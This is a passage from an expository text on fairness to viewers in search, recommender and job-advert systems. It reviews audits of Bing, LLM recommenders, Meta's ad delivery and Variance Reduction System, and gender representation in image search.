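The logarithm also avoids part of the problem. If a site's data overstate the minority's utility by a factor of two, perhaps because employers in the minority click more readily, the logarithm adds the same constant to every list's score, so the best list doesn't change. With the −1/*u*² curve, doubling the minority's recorded utility in the 80/20 example would make the sorted list the best one again. An auditor who only compared the two groups' recorded utilities would conclude that the minority was better served, at 2.35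 against 2.13.

In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) audited Microsoft's search engine, Bing, using 32 million page views from two weeks in 2016. Comparing satisfaction across groups was difficult because search engines infer it from signals such as whether someone stays on a clicked page for more than 30 seconds. If older people read more slowly, they will pass that mark more often, whether or not the page is any good.

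In the raw data, older users looked more satisfied on all four measures, and men and women looked equally satisfied. Mehrotra and colleagues then kept only searches for a particular site or page where people of every age had typed the same query, seen the same top eight results and ended with a long visit to the same one. Most of the age gap disappeared. Two other methods, which used a wider range of searches, found older users slightly more satisfied, and so did an audit of a competitor. They suspect that the remaining gap comes from differences between the groups that they didn't model.

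That doesn't quite show that Bing serves younger and older users equally well, because matching on the query tests only whether Bing treats the same search differently for different people. The matching excluded every search that failed, so it couldn't show whether young people's searches failed more often. It also removed differences in what people look for, and younger users typed more rare queries (39% of their searches, against 30% for older users). If a search engine handles rare queries badly, it serves the people who type more of them less well.

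### What audits of recommenders have found

Research on recommenders mostly measures quality by hiding some of the films or songs a person chose and checking whether the system recommends them. This counts hits the same way for everyone but doesn't measure how much each hit matters to the person. Using such tests on two datasets, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues found differences in quality between demographic groups in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018). The larger group didn't always get better results, so group size can't fully explain the differences. A replication, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), found lower quality for women and for older users. Usage of the service and the popularity of a person's tastes also strongly predicted quality, which suggests that some of the gap comes from how much data the system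 has on each person.

The more recent *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open language models as recommenders of films, jobs and music. It measured inequality in recommendation quality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. For films, the best model scored 0.13 between twelve groups defined by gender, age and occupation, but about 0.7 between individuals. Only 38% of viewers had even one of the films held back for testing among their ten recommendations. Some of the inequality between individuals must be luck, because each viewer's score depends on a few films, and averaging over a group reduces that noise. Still, a site that reports only group averages could describe this system as nearly equal even though most of its users got no hits.

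The job results were poor for everyone. Between 2% and 7% of job seekers had a hit, depending on the model, and the worst-served quarter of the groups averaged zero with all four models. Half of those groups had seven members or fewer, so at such low hit rates a zero is weak evidence of discrimination. Telling the models about attributes such as a person's gender and age usually made little difference to quality, but it made Ministral-8B's music recommendations about a third worse.

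Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, tested whether balancing the training data could close such gaps. They trained a language model to recommend films, then trained it again with equal numbers of examples from men and women. The share of users with a hit fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and the gap between men and women grew from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. Only 1,375 of the 4,995 users were women, so balancing meant drawing more examples from the same women's histories, which may be why it didn't help. With so few women, though, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about one point, so neither gender gap is clearly different from zero. The experiment doesn't support balancing by gender, but it is only weak evidence that doing so causes harm. Balancing by age narrowed the age gap without much loss of quality.

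Many other studies of language models ask whether recommendations change when the user mentions who she is. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) found that lists changed more with a stated age than with a stated gender. *HALF* (2025) reports that the recommendations of Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed fairly stable, while o4-mini's shifted most when the user was a minor. *FairEval* (2025) found that the amount ChatGPT 4o's film lists changed depended on the race the user mentioned. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) warns against comparing the studies' numbers directly because their tasks and methods differ so much.

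As with the rewritten CVs, some of the change may be noise. When Goksu and colleagues reworded the request without mentioning the user's identity, the old and new lists had an average overlap of 0.75, where 1 means identical. A changed list isn't necessarily worse, so an audit also has to test whether it contains fewer items the user would choose.

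## Which viewers are shown which jobs

A site can treat a job seeker unfairly by leaving out jobs she doesn't know about, even if she likes every job it recommends. Equal quality doesn't account for this, since it only measures how well a list suits its reader. Another standard of fairness to viewers, equal access to opportunities, compares what the lists contain: people with similar qualifications should have a similar chance of seeing the same jobs, or at least equally good ones.

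### When people click on different salaries

The two standards can conflict even when a site predicts its viewers' behaviour perfectly. In Burke's example, men click more optimistically on high-paying jobs than women do. A system that learns from clicks will show men more of those jobs, even if it never uses gender.

Suppose a site has two adverts for similar work, one paying $90,000 and the other $60,000. Among men who look at each advert, 6% click on the better-paid one and 4% click on the other. Among women, the rates are reversed. The site knows these rates exactly and puts the advert with the higher rate first. With the logarithmic position weights, both groups make 8.5 clicks per 100 viewers, so the quality of the results is equal. If clicks reflect what people want, neither group envies the other's list. But the average salary, weighted by attention, is about $71,600 on the women's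 list and $78,400 on the men's. If the page has room for only one advert, women see the $60,000 job and men see the $90,000 job.

Whether the women lose anything depends on why they click less on the better-paid job. Burke points out that some people prefer a lower-paid job with flexible hours, a shorter commute or better benefits, and a list that reflects this serves them well. Others may doubt that the employer would hire them, and a site that treats their doubt as a preference harms them. Such a site also harms a woman who always clicks on the best-paid job, if it predicts her clicks partly from those of other women. Burke concludes that personalisation alone won't produce equal salaries. The site's operator has to decide that salary is the outcome that matters, and then control how it differs between groups.

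### How skew arises without targeting

An employer can ask a platform to show a vacancy to everyone in a city and still reach mostly men. Each time someone opens a social network, the adverts aimed at that person compete for the space in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to score them:

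Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advert quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a delivery firm bids $5 a click and its advert has a quality score worth $0.05. The platform predicts that a man will click 2% of the time and a woman 1.6%, so the advert is worth $0.15 when the viewer is a man and $0.13 when the viewer is a woman. If the best rival advert is worth $0.14, the man sees the job and the woman doesn't. In a ranked list, a slightly lower score might move a candidate down one place, but the auction picks only one advert, so a modest difference in predicted clicks can decide whether a whole group sees the job.

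Competition can have the same effect when the predictions are equal. If shops bid more for women's attention, the best rival advert might be worth $0.17 when the viewer is a woman, and the job advert would lose to it even at $0.15. A fixed budget adds to the problem, because the platform gets more clicks for the money by showing the advert to viewers who are cheaper to reach. In an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), adverts for careers in science and technology were meant to be neutral but reached more men. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) attributes this to women being more expensive to reach.

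Corpus and Koenecke list a third cause, that groups may really differ in how often they respond to an advert. Even a perfectly accurate system would then deliver the advert unevenly, as in Burke's example.

### Audits of job adverts

The platforms have changed since audits first documented this skew. Datta and colleagues (2015) found that Google accounts set to female saw fewer adverts related to high-paying jobs, but they couldn't tell whether Google's algorithm or other advertisers caused the difference. Ali and colleagues (2019) aimed Facebook adverts for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver at audiences balanced by gender and race. The adverts still reached skewed audiences, and the researchers traced this to Facebook's delivery algorithm after ruling out targeting and competition from other advertisers.

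Facebook could still reply that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. This matters legally because Title VII lets employers prefer people who have the qualifications a job genuinely requires. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore advertised real vacancies in pairs. The jobs in each pair needed similar qualifications, but one was at an employer or in an industry with far more women.

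| Job | Employer where men predominate | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 18% of these jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of these jobs at jewellers) |

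Both adverts in a pair ran at the same time and targeted the same audience, so a difference in who was qualified or online would affect both equally. The researchers spent up to $50 on each advert and repeated each comparison on three audiences. On Facebook, the two adverts reached significantly different mixes of men and women in all nine comparisons. For example, men always made up a larger share of the people who saw the Domino's advert than of those who saw the Instacart one.

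On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons showed a significant skew, and it was barely significant. Nine fair comparisons at this level of significance would produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of skew. But the LinkedIn test was also less sensitive, because LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender. The researchers inferred it from viewers' county, which was missing for between 31% and 44% of the showings in one set of runs. In that set, women received 49% of the Domino's showings that the researchers could classify and 54% of the Instacart ones. With fewer than 500 classified showings for each advert, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The study therefore found a smaller skew on LinkedIn than on Facebook, but it doesn't rule out a skew on LinkedIn.

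Pairing the adverts rules out qualifications as the explanation, but not interest. More men than women may want to deliver pizza, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues tested part of this by changing the goal they gave Facebook. They first asked it to find people likely to act on the advert, as most employers would. When they instead asked it to show the advert to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant skew. An employer can therefore get a skewed audience without asking for clicks, which makes it harder for the platform to blame the employer.

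The campaign group Global Witness found bigger gaps with a simpler design in 2022 and 2023. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, as a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the viewers of ads for jobs that men usually do, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher. The tests covered the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to the US television station KVIA. They measure who saw each ad but don't control for qualifications or interest, so they can't show how much of the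 gap was unjustified.

Corpus and Koenecke studied adverts that a US state agency ran on Google Search for a website with advice and grants for people starting a business. Women own only 39% of US businesses, and the agency hoped to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, Google consistently showed the adverts more to users it had labelled male. The adverts were for business support, not jobs, but a woman who never sees one misses an opportunity, as she would with a job advert.

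### Audits of recommended jobs

Job boards usually recommend vacancies to people who have filled in a profile, so auditors can test them with invented profiles. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes an audit in which Zhang and Kuhn created profiles on four Chinese job boards. The profiles differed only in gender, and the researchers recorded the recommendations every two weeks. This method shows whether the gender field itself changes the list and, unlike an advert audit, doesn't depend on who is online or how real people click on the test adverts. It can't detect the skew in Burke's example, because that skew comes from real men and women behaving differently.

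*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of job suggestions from language models, collected more than 2,000 answers from ChatGPT and LLaMA. Both models often suggested managerial and software jobs to everyone, but they suggested assistant and administrative roles more often to women, and trades such as electrician and plumber more often to men.

The gaps in two 2026 studies are smaller. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the profiles of 12 invented women and 12 invented men, all Italian graduates under 35, and asked it three times per profile to suggest jobs. The suggested job titles and industries did not differ significantly by gender, but the adjectives the model used to describe the people did. With only 24 profiles, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in the jobs suggested.

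*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) has a better check on noise. It measures the overlap between two lists of five job titles by dividing the number of titles they share by the number of different titles across both. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same request twice, the average overlap was 0.517. When only the gender on the résumé changed, it was 0.527. An auditor with only the second figure might have concluded that gender changed about a third of the list, but repeating the same request changed it about as much. This check covered one model and eight résumés.

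The study still found a small difference in the kind of job shown. In all ten sets of results, the first title on the list was managerial more often for male résumés, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and the difference was significant in eight. The male résumés also contained more leadership phrases, such as "senior manager", so the difference may come from wording rather than gender. If men do use such phrases more often, women would see fewer managerial jobs whether the cause is wording or gender.

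### Even reach as a measure

*Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* turns the concern behind the advert audits into something a ranking system can aim for, called balanced exposure to user groups. For each advert *i* and each group of viewers *G*, it calculates

Reach(*i*, *G*) = (exposure that *i* gets from viewers in *G*) / (total exposure available from viewers in *G*)

and compares this with the average across the groups. In the two-advert example, the better-paid job gets 61% of the men's attention and 39% of the women's, while even reach would make the two shares equal. Dividing by each group's total matters because groups use sites to different extents. If men account for 60% of all the time spent on a site, an advert that gets half its attention from women has reached the women disproportionately.

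The system then maximises viewer utility minus a penalty that grows with these gaps, and the platform sets the penalty's weight. If the weight were high enough to remove the gap, the two-advert site would lose 4.3% of its clicks.

If every advert reaches men and women equally, both groups also see the same average salary. The reverse isn't true, because a site could show men engineering jobs and women nursing jobs that pay the same. That site would pass Burke's salary test, but a woman who wanted to be an engineer would have good reason to complain.

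Equal reach is the wrong target when only some people can do the job. If 90% of a city's qualified nurses are women, showing a nursing vacancy equally to all men and all women wastes most of the showings to men. A better test would compare qualified men with qualified women, as Imana and colleagues do by using qualified people who are online as their baseline. Like any test based on merit, this comparison is weakened by the possibility that past exclusion explains why few men or few women qualify. It also makes little difference for jobs that need hardly any prior training, such as delivery driving, where equal reach across the whole audience is a sensible default.

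The advertiser may also want a different balance from the one on the platform. The state agency in Corpus and Koenecke's study aimed for the population's 50/50 split, whatever the mix of people searching. Another public body might care most about reaching Spanish speakers, whom a rule about gender or race doesn't directly protect. Reach is also hard to measure because Google has no gender label for many users. People without a label are more likely to be poor or non-binary, and Google doesn't let advertisers target them directly. An advertiser that splits its budget between the male and female labels excludes them. Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that included them. It reduced the skew and cost less than targeting everyone by label.

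If a platform shows a job to nobody, its reach is equal across groups, so gaps in reach should be reported together with total reach.

### Meta's system for evening out delivery

The largest attempt to enforce even reach came out of a US lawsuit over housing adverts. Meta settled with the Department of Justice in 2022 and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) dates its launch to 2023, first for housing and later for jobs and credit. Meta extended the system to jobs voluntarily. The settlement covers only housing, so its targets don't apply to job adverts.

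The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the adverts, from any advertiser, that Meta showed to the target audience over the last 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the showings of this particular advert. For men and women, the gap is

Variance = ½ × (|eligible ratio − delivery ratio| for men + |eligible ratio − delivery ratio| for women)

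If men should get 50% of the showings but get 40%, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of all showings would have to move from women to men. Meta reduces this variance by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular viewers. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 showings, 91.7% must have a variance by gender of no more than 10%, and 81% must meet the same limit by estimated race.

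The part of the system that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the viewer, without their gender or race, and learns which adjustments tend to reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if this works, the effect is the same as using gender and race directly. The system may therefore face the same legal objection as a ranking that takes group membership into account.

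Imana and colleagues (2025) point out that the settlement counts showings rather than people. An advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero if the target were half and half. The settlement also counts every advert equally, however large. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the showings, so a platform that is allowed to miss the target on 19% of adverts could leave most showings unadjusted. The paper presents this as a loophole but has no evidence that Meta uses it.

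The researchers then tested the system by running the same advert twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They did this 36 times with adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and gender. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The gender gaps were mostly small even without the system. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratio from the results of the adverts that used the system, which may make those adverts look closer to the target than they were. Still, this alone is unlikely to explain a consistent improvement in 18 comparisons.

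The system also reduced the number of people who saw the adverts by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advert less. Philosophers call this levelling down, and hiding good jobs from the nurse to match the marine biologist's list has the same fault.

The only direct test of the system's effect under the employment label is much less encouraging. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as housing, about 43% of its showings went to Black users. Under the employment and credit labels, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% they found without the system. The test used one advert on three audiences, and the advert wasn't for a job, so the test needs repeating with real vacancies. For now, there is no good evidence that Meta's system evens out job adverts as well as it does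 housing adverts.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most of the 36 comparisons with Meta's system, this reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal reach, since some groups cost more to reach. US platforms don't let employers target job adverts by gender or race, so Meta would have to split the budget itself.

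### Rulings in Europe and the AI Act

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Facebook users in the Netherlands. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, says in its statement *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited discrimination* that the Institute treated showing vacancies as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. The Institute accepted Global Witness's tests as enough to presume discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut the presumption.

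The complainants therefore didn't have to show how the algorithm worked or that Meta intended the result, which outsiders could hardly have done. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps against it. MediaLaws reports that Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). According to NDTV, the watchdog recommended measures to make job adverts non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report on them. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

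When Global Witness complained to British regulators, a Facebook spokesperson said that the system tries to show people the adverts they "will be most interested in". This defends the quality of the results, and it could be true even if women see few adverts for mechanic jobs. The Dutch and French bodies looked instead at who saw the job adverts.

The EU's AI Act will add duties that apply before anyone complains. The employment entry in its list of high-risk uses includes both placing targeted job adverts and filtering applications, so it covers job seekers as viewers and as candidates. Developers of high-risk systems will have to, among other things, check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses to December 2, 2027. The Act doesn't set a standard for how evenly a job advert has to reach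 men and women. The employment entry also covers systems intended for recruitment, so Meta may argue that a general advertising system falls outside it.

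## What a list of results teaches its viewers about the world

Search results can be useful to a job seeker and show her the same vacancies as a man with her experience, yet still give her a false idea of who does those jobs. *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington study, reported that in July 2013 women were 11% of the people in Google's top 100 images for "CEO" but 27% of chief executives in the United States. A viewer who treated those images as a representative sample would conclude that about one chief executive in nine is a woman.

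A third standard of fairness to viewers is therefore a fair picture, meaning that the mix of people in the results shouldn't mislead anyone about the world. Unlike equal quality and equal access, this standard doesn't compare one viewer with another, because everyone who types "CEO" could get the same page and draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

### Misled viewers and people left out

Skewed results can harm viewers by giving them a false belief about who does a job or sits in a parliament. A girl who sees only men doing a job may give up the idea of doing it herself. Skewed results can also harm the people missing from them. In a recruiter's search, those people are candidates who lose a chance of work. In an image search, the candidates are pictures, often of models, so a woman who runs a company isn't competing for a place. The results still harm her indirectly if investors who have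 seen mostly male chief executives take her less seriously.

Either harm can occur without the other. A viewer who already knows the real share of women among CEOs is not misled by the CEO page, but a photographer whose pictures of women rank low still loses sales. Viewers can also be harmed when the people pictured are dead and gain nothing from a higher rank. Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025), in *Invisible in Search?*, collected Google's top 50 images for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 locations, in the local languages, and found that men dominated the results. Viewers of these results may learn little about what women in particular suffered.

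### Three standards for one occupation

Suppose a job is 90% male because employers refused for decades to hire women, and a page of image results for that job has room for ten pictures. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) discusses three ways to choose the mix of men and women and doesn't endorse any of them.

If women hold one in ten jobs in an occupation, a page of ten results that matches reality shows one woman. This gives the viewer the correct proportion but doesn't explain it, and she may conclude that women don't suit the job. The number of women shown also depends on which population the page is meant to match. If women are 30% of this year's trainees, a page about people entering the job would show three.

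Some search terms don't describe a real population that the results could be compared with. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, searched for "artificial intelligence" on six search engines. The results usually showed AI as a human-like figure or a brain, and the figures with a recognisable race were almost always white. A designer who objects to this needs a standard that doesn't depend on real proportions.

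Showing men and women equally puts five women on a page of ten pictures. A girl choosing a career sees that women do the job, but someone who treats the page as a sample of the profession will think that women are no longer excluded from it. Showing groups equally also gets harder as the number of groups grows, because ten pictures can't cover a dozen ethnic groups evenly.

The remaining option is to show what viewers find relevant, even if that exaggerates the stereotype. To test what viewers prefer, Kay and colleagues built pages of eight pictures with different mixes of men and women, then asked participants to choose one picture for a business presentation and rate the whole page. Participants were more likely to choose a picture of the gender that dominates the job, and gave higher ratings to pages that leaned the same way. This held after the researchers allowed for how professional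 or attractive each picture looked. For jobs split evenly between men and women, the study found no significant difference between ratings of all-male and all-female pages, which suggests that participants had no general preference for men.

### Why accurate sorting exaggerates a majority

If viewers prefer the typical picture, sorting by relevance can make a majority look larger than it is, even when every relevance score is correct. Suppose 90% of the people who search for pictures of people in a certain job want to see a man, 10% want to see a woman, and the pictures are otherwise equally good. Men then take all ten places in the results, as they would if only 51% of viewers wanted to see a man.

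| Standard | Women among ten pictures, job that is 90% male | Women among ten pictures, job that is 70% female |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the real share | 1 | 7 |
| Showing men and women equally | 5 | 5 |
| Sorting by relevance, if viewers' wishes mirror the workforce | 0 | 10 |

Smaller preferences have a similar effect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pictures show men, the other 100 show women, and the relevance scores of each gender follow a bell curve. If the men's average score is half a standard deviation higher, women will hold fewer than 3% of the top ten places on average, although they appear in 10% of the pictures. The top of a list magnifies small differences because only extreme scores reach it.

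For the 90% male job, the first two standards both require more women than sorting provides, so the only defence of the sorted page is that viewers like it. But viewers' expectations shape what they find relevant, and the results may in turn shape those expectations, which weakens this defence. Kay and colleagues suggest that people might come to rate a balanced page more highly if it changed their idea of the job, but they didn't test this.

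Whether to show one woman or five depends on why people are searching. Someone who wants to know who does the job needs the real share of women, while a teacher illustrating a careers lesson has good reason to want both genders. A search engine usually can't determine the searcher's purpose. Stating the real share beside a balanced page might serve both kinds of searcher, though none of the experiments described here tested this.

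### What audits of image search have found

Most audits of image search find that women's share of the pictures for a job is a few points below their share of its workers. Kay and colleagues compared Google's top 100 images for 45 occupations with US employment figures. For a job that was half women, they estimated that about 45% of the pictures would show women (margin of error 39% to 48%). They found weaker evidence that the results also exaggerated stereotypes, and it fell just short of statistical significance. Where both effects occur, both lower women's share of the pictures in jobs dominated by men, but they roughly cancel out in jobs dominated by women.

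*An Image of Society* (2021) repeated the comparison with 2020 data and found little improvement. Women were 42% of the results for a job that was half women. People of colour were 16% of the results for a job where they were 22% of workers, the same as their share of the US workforce.

The largest audit is *Online images amplify gender bias*, by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024). In August 2020 they collected Google's top 100 images for each of 3,495 categories of people, from "neighbour" to "doctor", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. They could match 685 occupations to official US figures. Converted into shares, their results show that women made up an average of 42.5% of the faces in the pictures and 46% of the workers.

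They also asked 2,500 people which gender they associated with each category. On a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), Google's images were only 0.025 more male than these answers. One would expect roughly this from a system that ranks pictures by what people find fitting, although other explanations are possible. A shortage of pictures is not a good explanation, since Guilbeault says in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business that there are plenty of images of both men and women in every occupation the study covered.

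Evidence is mixed on whether image search results exaggerate gender imbalances in jobs. Pew Research Center's 2018 study, *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, found that men were overrepresented in the results for most of the jobs it examined. But according to HR Dive's report on the study, one gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs and dominated only 21% of the image searches. The most segregated jobs therefore often looked more mixed in the results than they were.

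Pew also found that women appeared further down the page for many jobs, which a count of the top 100 pictures doesn't show. Feng, a researcher quoted by the University of Washington about a later audit, says that people spend most of their time on the first page and might see more diversity if they scrolled further. An audit of what viewers see should therefore weight each result by the attention it receives.

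For some searches, such as "person", results that match reality would also show men and women about equally, so a skew is especially hard to justify. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries, and three months later in 52. Men were about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. The share of men tended to be higher in countries with more gender inequality. In the 30 countries measured both times, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.60, so one audit is only a rough guide to the results a few months later.

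These audits cover search engines, not the image generators that now handle some of the same requests. They also use searches that researchers chose, and *Perceptions in Pixels* points out that this has confined the research to narrow categories such as occupations. An audit of results for "CEO" doesn't show how often people search for the term, or how much of their view of the world comes from such pages.

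### Parliaments and elections

Google does better on political searches. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, searched in August 2023 for images of people in 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries. Women were 29.2% of the people pictured for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, while women held 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide.

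The average hides errors in both directions. The results showed significantly too few women for 20 chambers and significantly too many for 21. For the US Senate, women's share of the pictures was about six percentage points too low. A voter usually looks up one parliament, so an excess of women in another country's results doesn't correct the impression she gets. A second audit, in March 2024, covered 11 countries with 20 automated users in each of 11 locations. It again found that countries with more women in parliament had more women in the results.

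The same three researchers also studied a real campaign in *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2025). They searched for the names of all 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections, three weeks and one week before the vote. Women were 38.7% of the people in the images in the first round and 39.1% in the second, against 42.5% of the names on party lists. The gap is significant but only three or four points. It is also a looser measure than the one from the CEO search, because a search for one candidate's name also returns pictures of other people. Searches for women returned about as many men as women, while searches for men returned more men.

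Google's text results gave news sites about three or four percentage points less prominence for women candidates than for men. Candidates with more prominent news coverage received more votes, while the share of women in a candidate's image results didn't predict her votes. The study can't establish that search results caused the difference in votes, since a strong candidate attracts both reporters and voters.

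### How far results change beliefs

Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, the same people looked at a page of pictures with an altered mix of men and women and answered again. The paper doesn't state how many took part. The second answers fitted this formula:

New estimate = 0.07 + 0.07 × (women's share of the pictures) + 0.80 × (old estimate)

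Later work, such as *Representativeness and face-ism*, often describes this as a 7% shift in people's perceptions. The 0.07 is a weight, however, so beliefs would move by seven points only if a page went from all men to all women. For the job that is 90% male, replacing a page showing one woman with a page showing five would raise the average estimate of women's share by 2.8 points. A balanced page would therefore probably do little to mislead people about familiar jobs, but also little to change their minds.

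Rohrbach and colleagues found a much stronger effect for parliaments. They had 607 people in the United States and the United Kingdom look for at least 20 seconds at an imitation page of Google results for their country's lower chamber. People who saw equal numbers of men and women were then almost exactly right on average about women's share, while those who saw one woman for every nine men guessed about 11 points too low. Participants gave an estimate both before and after seeing the page, which could have encouraged them to change their answer. In a second experiment, with 781 Americans, people gave an estimate only afterwards, and the difference was similar. Pages with few non-white politicians also lowered estimates of the non-white share by about 11 points in that experiment.

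In the first experiment, a difference of about 40 points in the pictures moved beliefs by 11 points. That is roughly four times the effect Kay and colleagues measured, perhaps because voters are less sure who sits in parliament than who works as a nurse. The skewed pages were also far more extreme than Google's average results. If the effect is proportional, an error of six points, like the one for the US Senate, would shift estimates by less than two points.

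The lower estimates had small effects. People who thought there were fewer women in parliament rated women's chances of winning elections lower on a scale from −5 to 5, and the researchers attribute 0.17 points of that drop to the pictures. These people also felt slightly less sure that government listens to people like them.

The biggest effects appear when viewers know nothing about the subject. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans image results for four obscure trades (chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker, or wigmaker). Each participant saw results with nine men to every woman for some trades and equal numbers for others. When asked who was more likely to do the job, participants named a woman 58% of the time after seeing balanced pages and 31% after skewed ones. They also chose the woman from a pair of applicants about 24 percentage points more often after balanced pages. Two follow-ups,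 with 137 and 128 people, found that pages with 70% women shifted judgements towards women.

Most of the change came from the balanced pages. The skewed pages had little effect because participants already assumed that an unfamiliar worker was a man. For an obscure job, then, a page that is 90% male may do harm mainly by leaving that assumption in place.

Guilbeault and colleagues compared pictures with text. They recruited 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. One group looked up 22 occupations on Google Images, another looked them up on Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as "apple". People who searched for images came away with stronger gender associations than those who searched for text. Participants used real search results, which makes the experiment more lifelike than the others. But it compared formats, not different mixes of pictures, so a designer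 can't use it to decide how many women to show.

All these experiments measured beliefs or judgements, not career choices. The closest evidence on ambition comes from *An Image of Society*, which showed people results with different proportions of women and people of colour. Both the mix and the viewer's gender and race affected how much people felt they would belong in the occupation. Feeling out of place might put somebody off a career, but a page of pictures is only one of many things that influence that choice.

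It is also unclear how long the effects last, because Kay and colleagues, Vlasceanu and Amodio, and Rohrbach and colleagues all asked their questions shortly after showing the pictures. They suggest that small shifts may add up over years, and Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, which holds that heavy exposure to television gradually shapes people's view of reality. One reason to doubt this is that people's guesses about familiar jobs tracked the real figures closely before they saw any altered results. But Google's results also track the real figures fairly closely, so good guesses don't prove that the results have no influence.

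### When a fair picture suits the candidates too

Alternating men and women in the list of six engineers gives viewers a fairer picture and is also fairer to the candidates. A recruiter who reads only the first three names on the sorted list sees only men and may conclude that no women applied. An alternating list corrects that impression, and tossing a coin to decide whether a man or a woman goes first also gives the two groups equal exposure.

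Treating candidates fairly doesn't guarantee that each viewer sees an accurate list, or vice versa. Suppose an image library has 100 pictures of people doing a job that is 90% male, ten of them of women, and draws ten at random for each search. Every picture has the same chance of being shown, so the library is fair to the photographers, but about a third of viewers will see no women. The library could instead show the same picture of a woman on every page, along with nine pictures of men. Every viewer would then see the right share of women, but the other nine pictures of women would never be shown.

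Giving each picture exposure in proportion to its relevance doesn't help viewers either. With relevances of 0.9 for the men and 0.1 for the women, the pictures of women would get about 1% of the attention, because there are fewer of them and each has a lower relevance. If each page instead showed five women and five men, each picture of a woman would appear nine times as often as each picture of a man. A photographer whose pictures are all of men could fairly ask why his work should be shown less often for the sake of what viewers learn.

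## When fairness to one side costs the other

Making results fairer to viewers can reduce the attention a photographer gets. Viewers can also lose out when a rule meant to be fair to candidates moves attention towards less relevant ones. The loss can range from nothing to almost everything, depending mainly on how strict the rule is and how much viewers agree about which candidates are best.

### Protecting one side can leave the other with nothing

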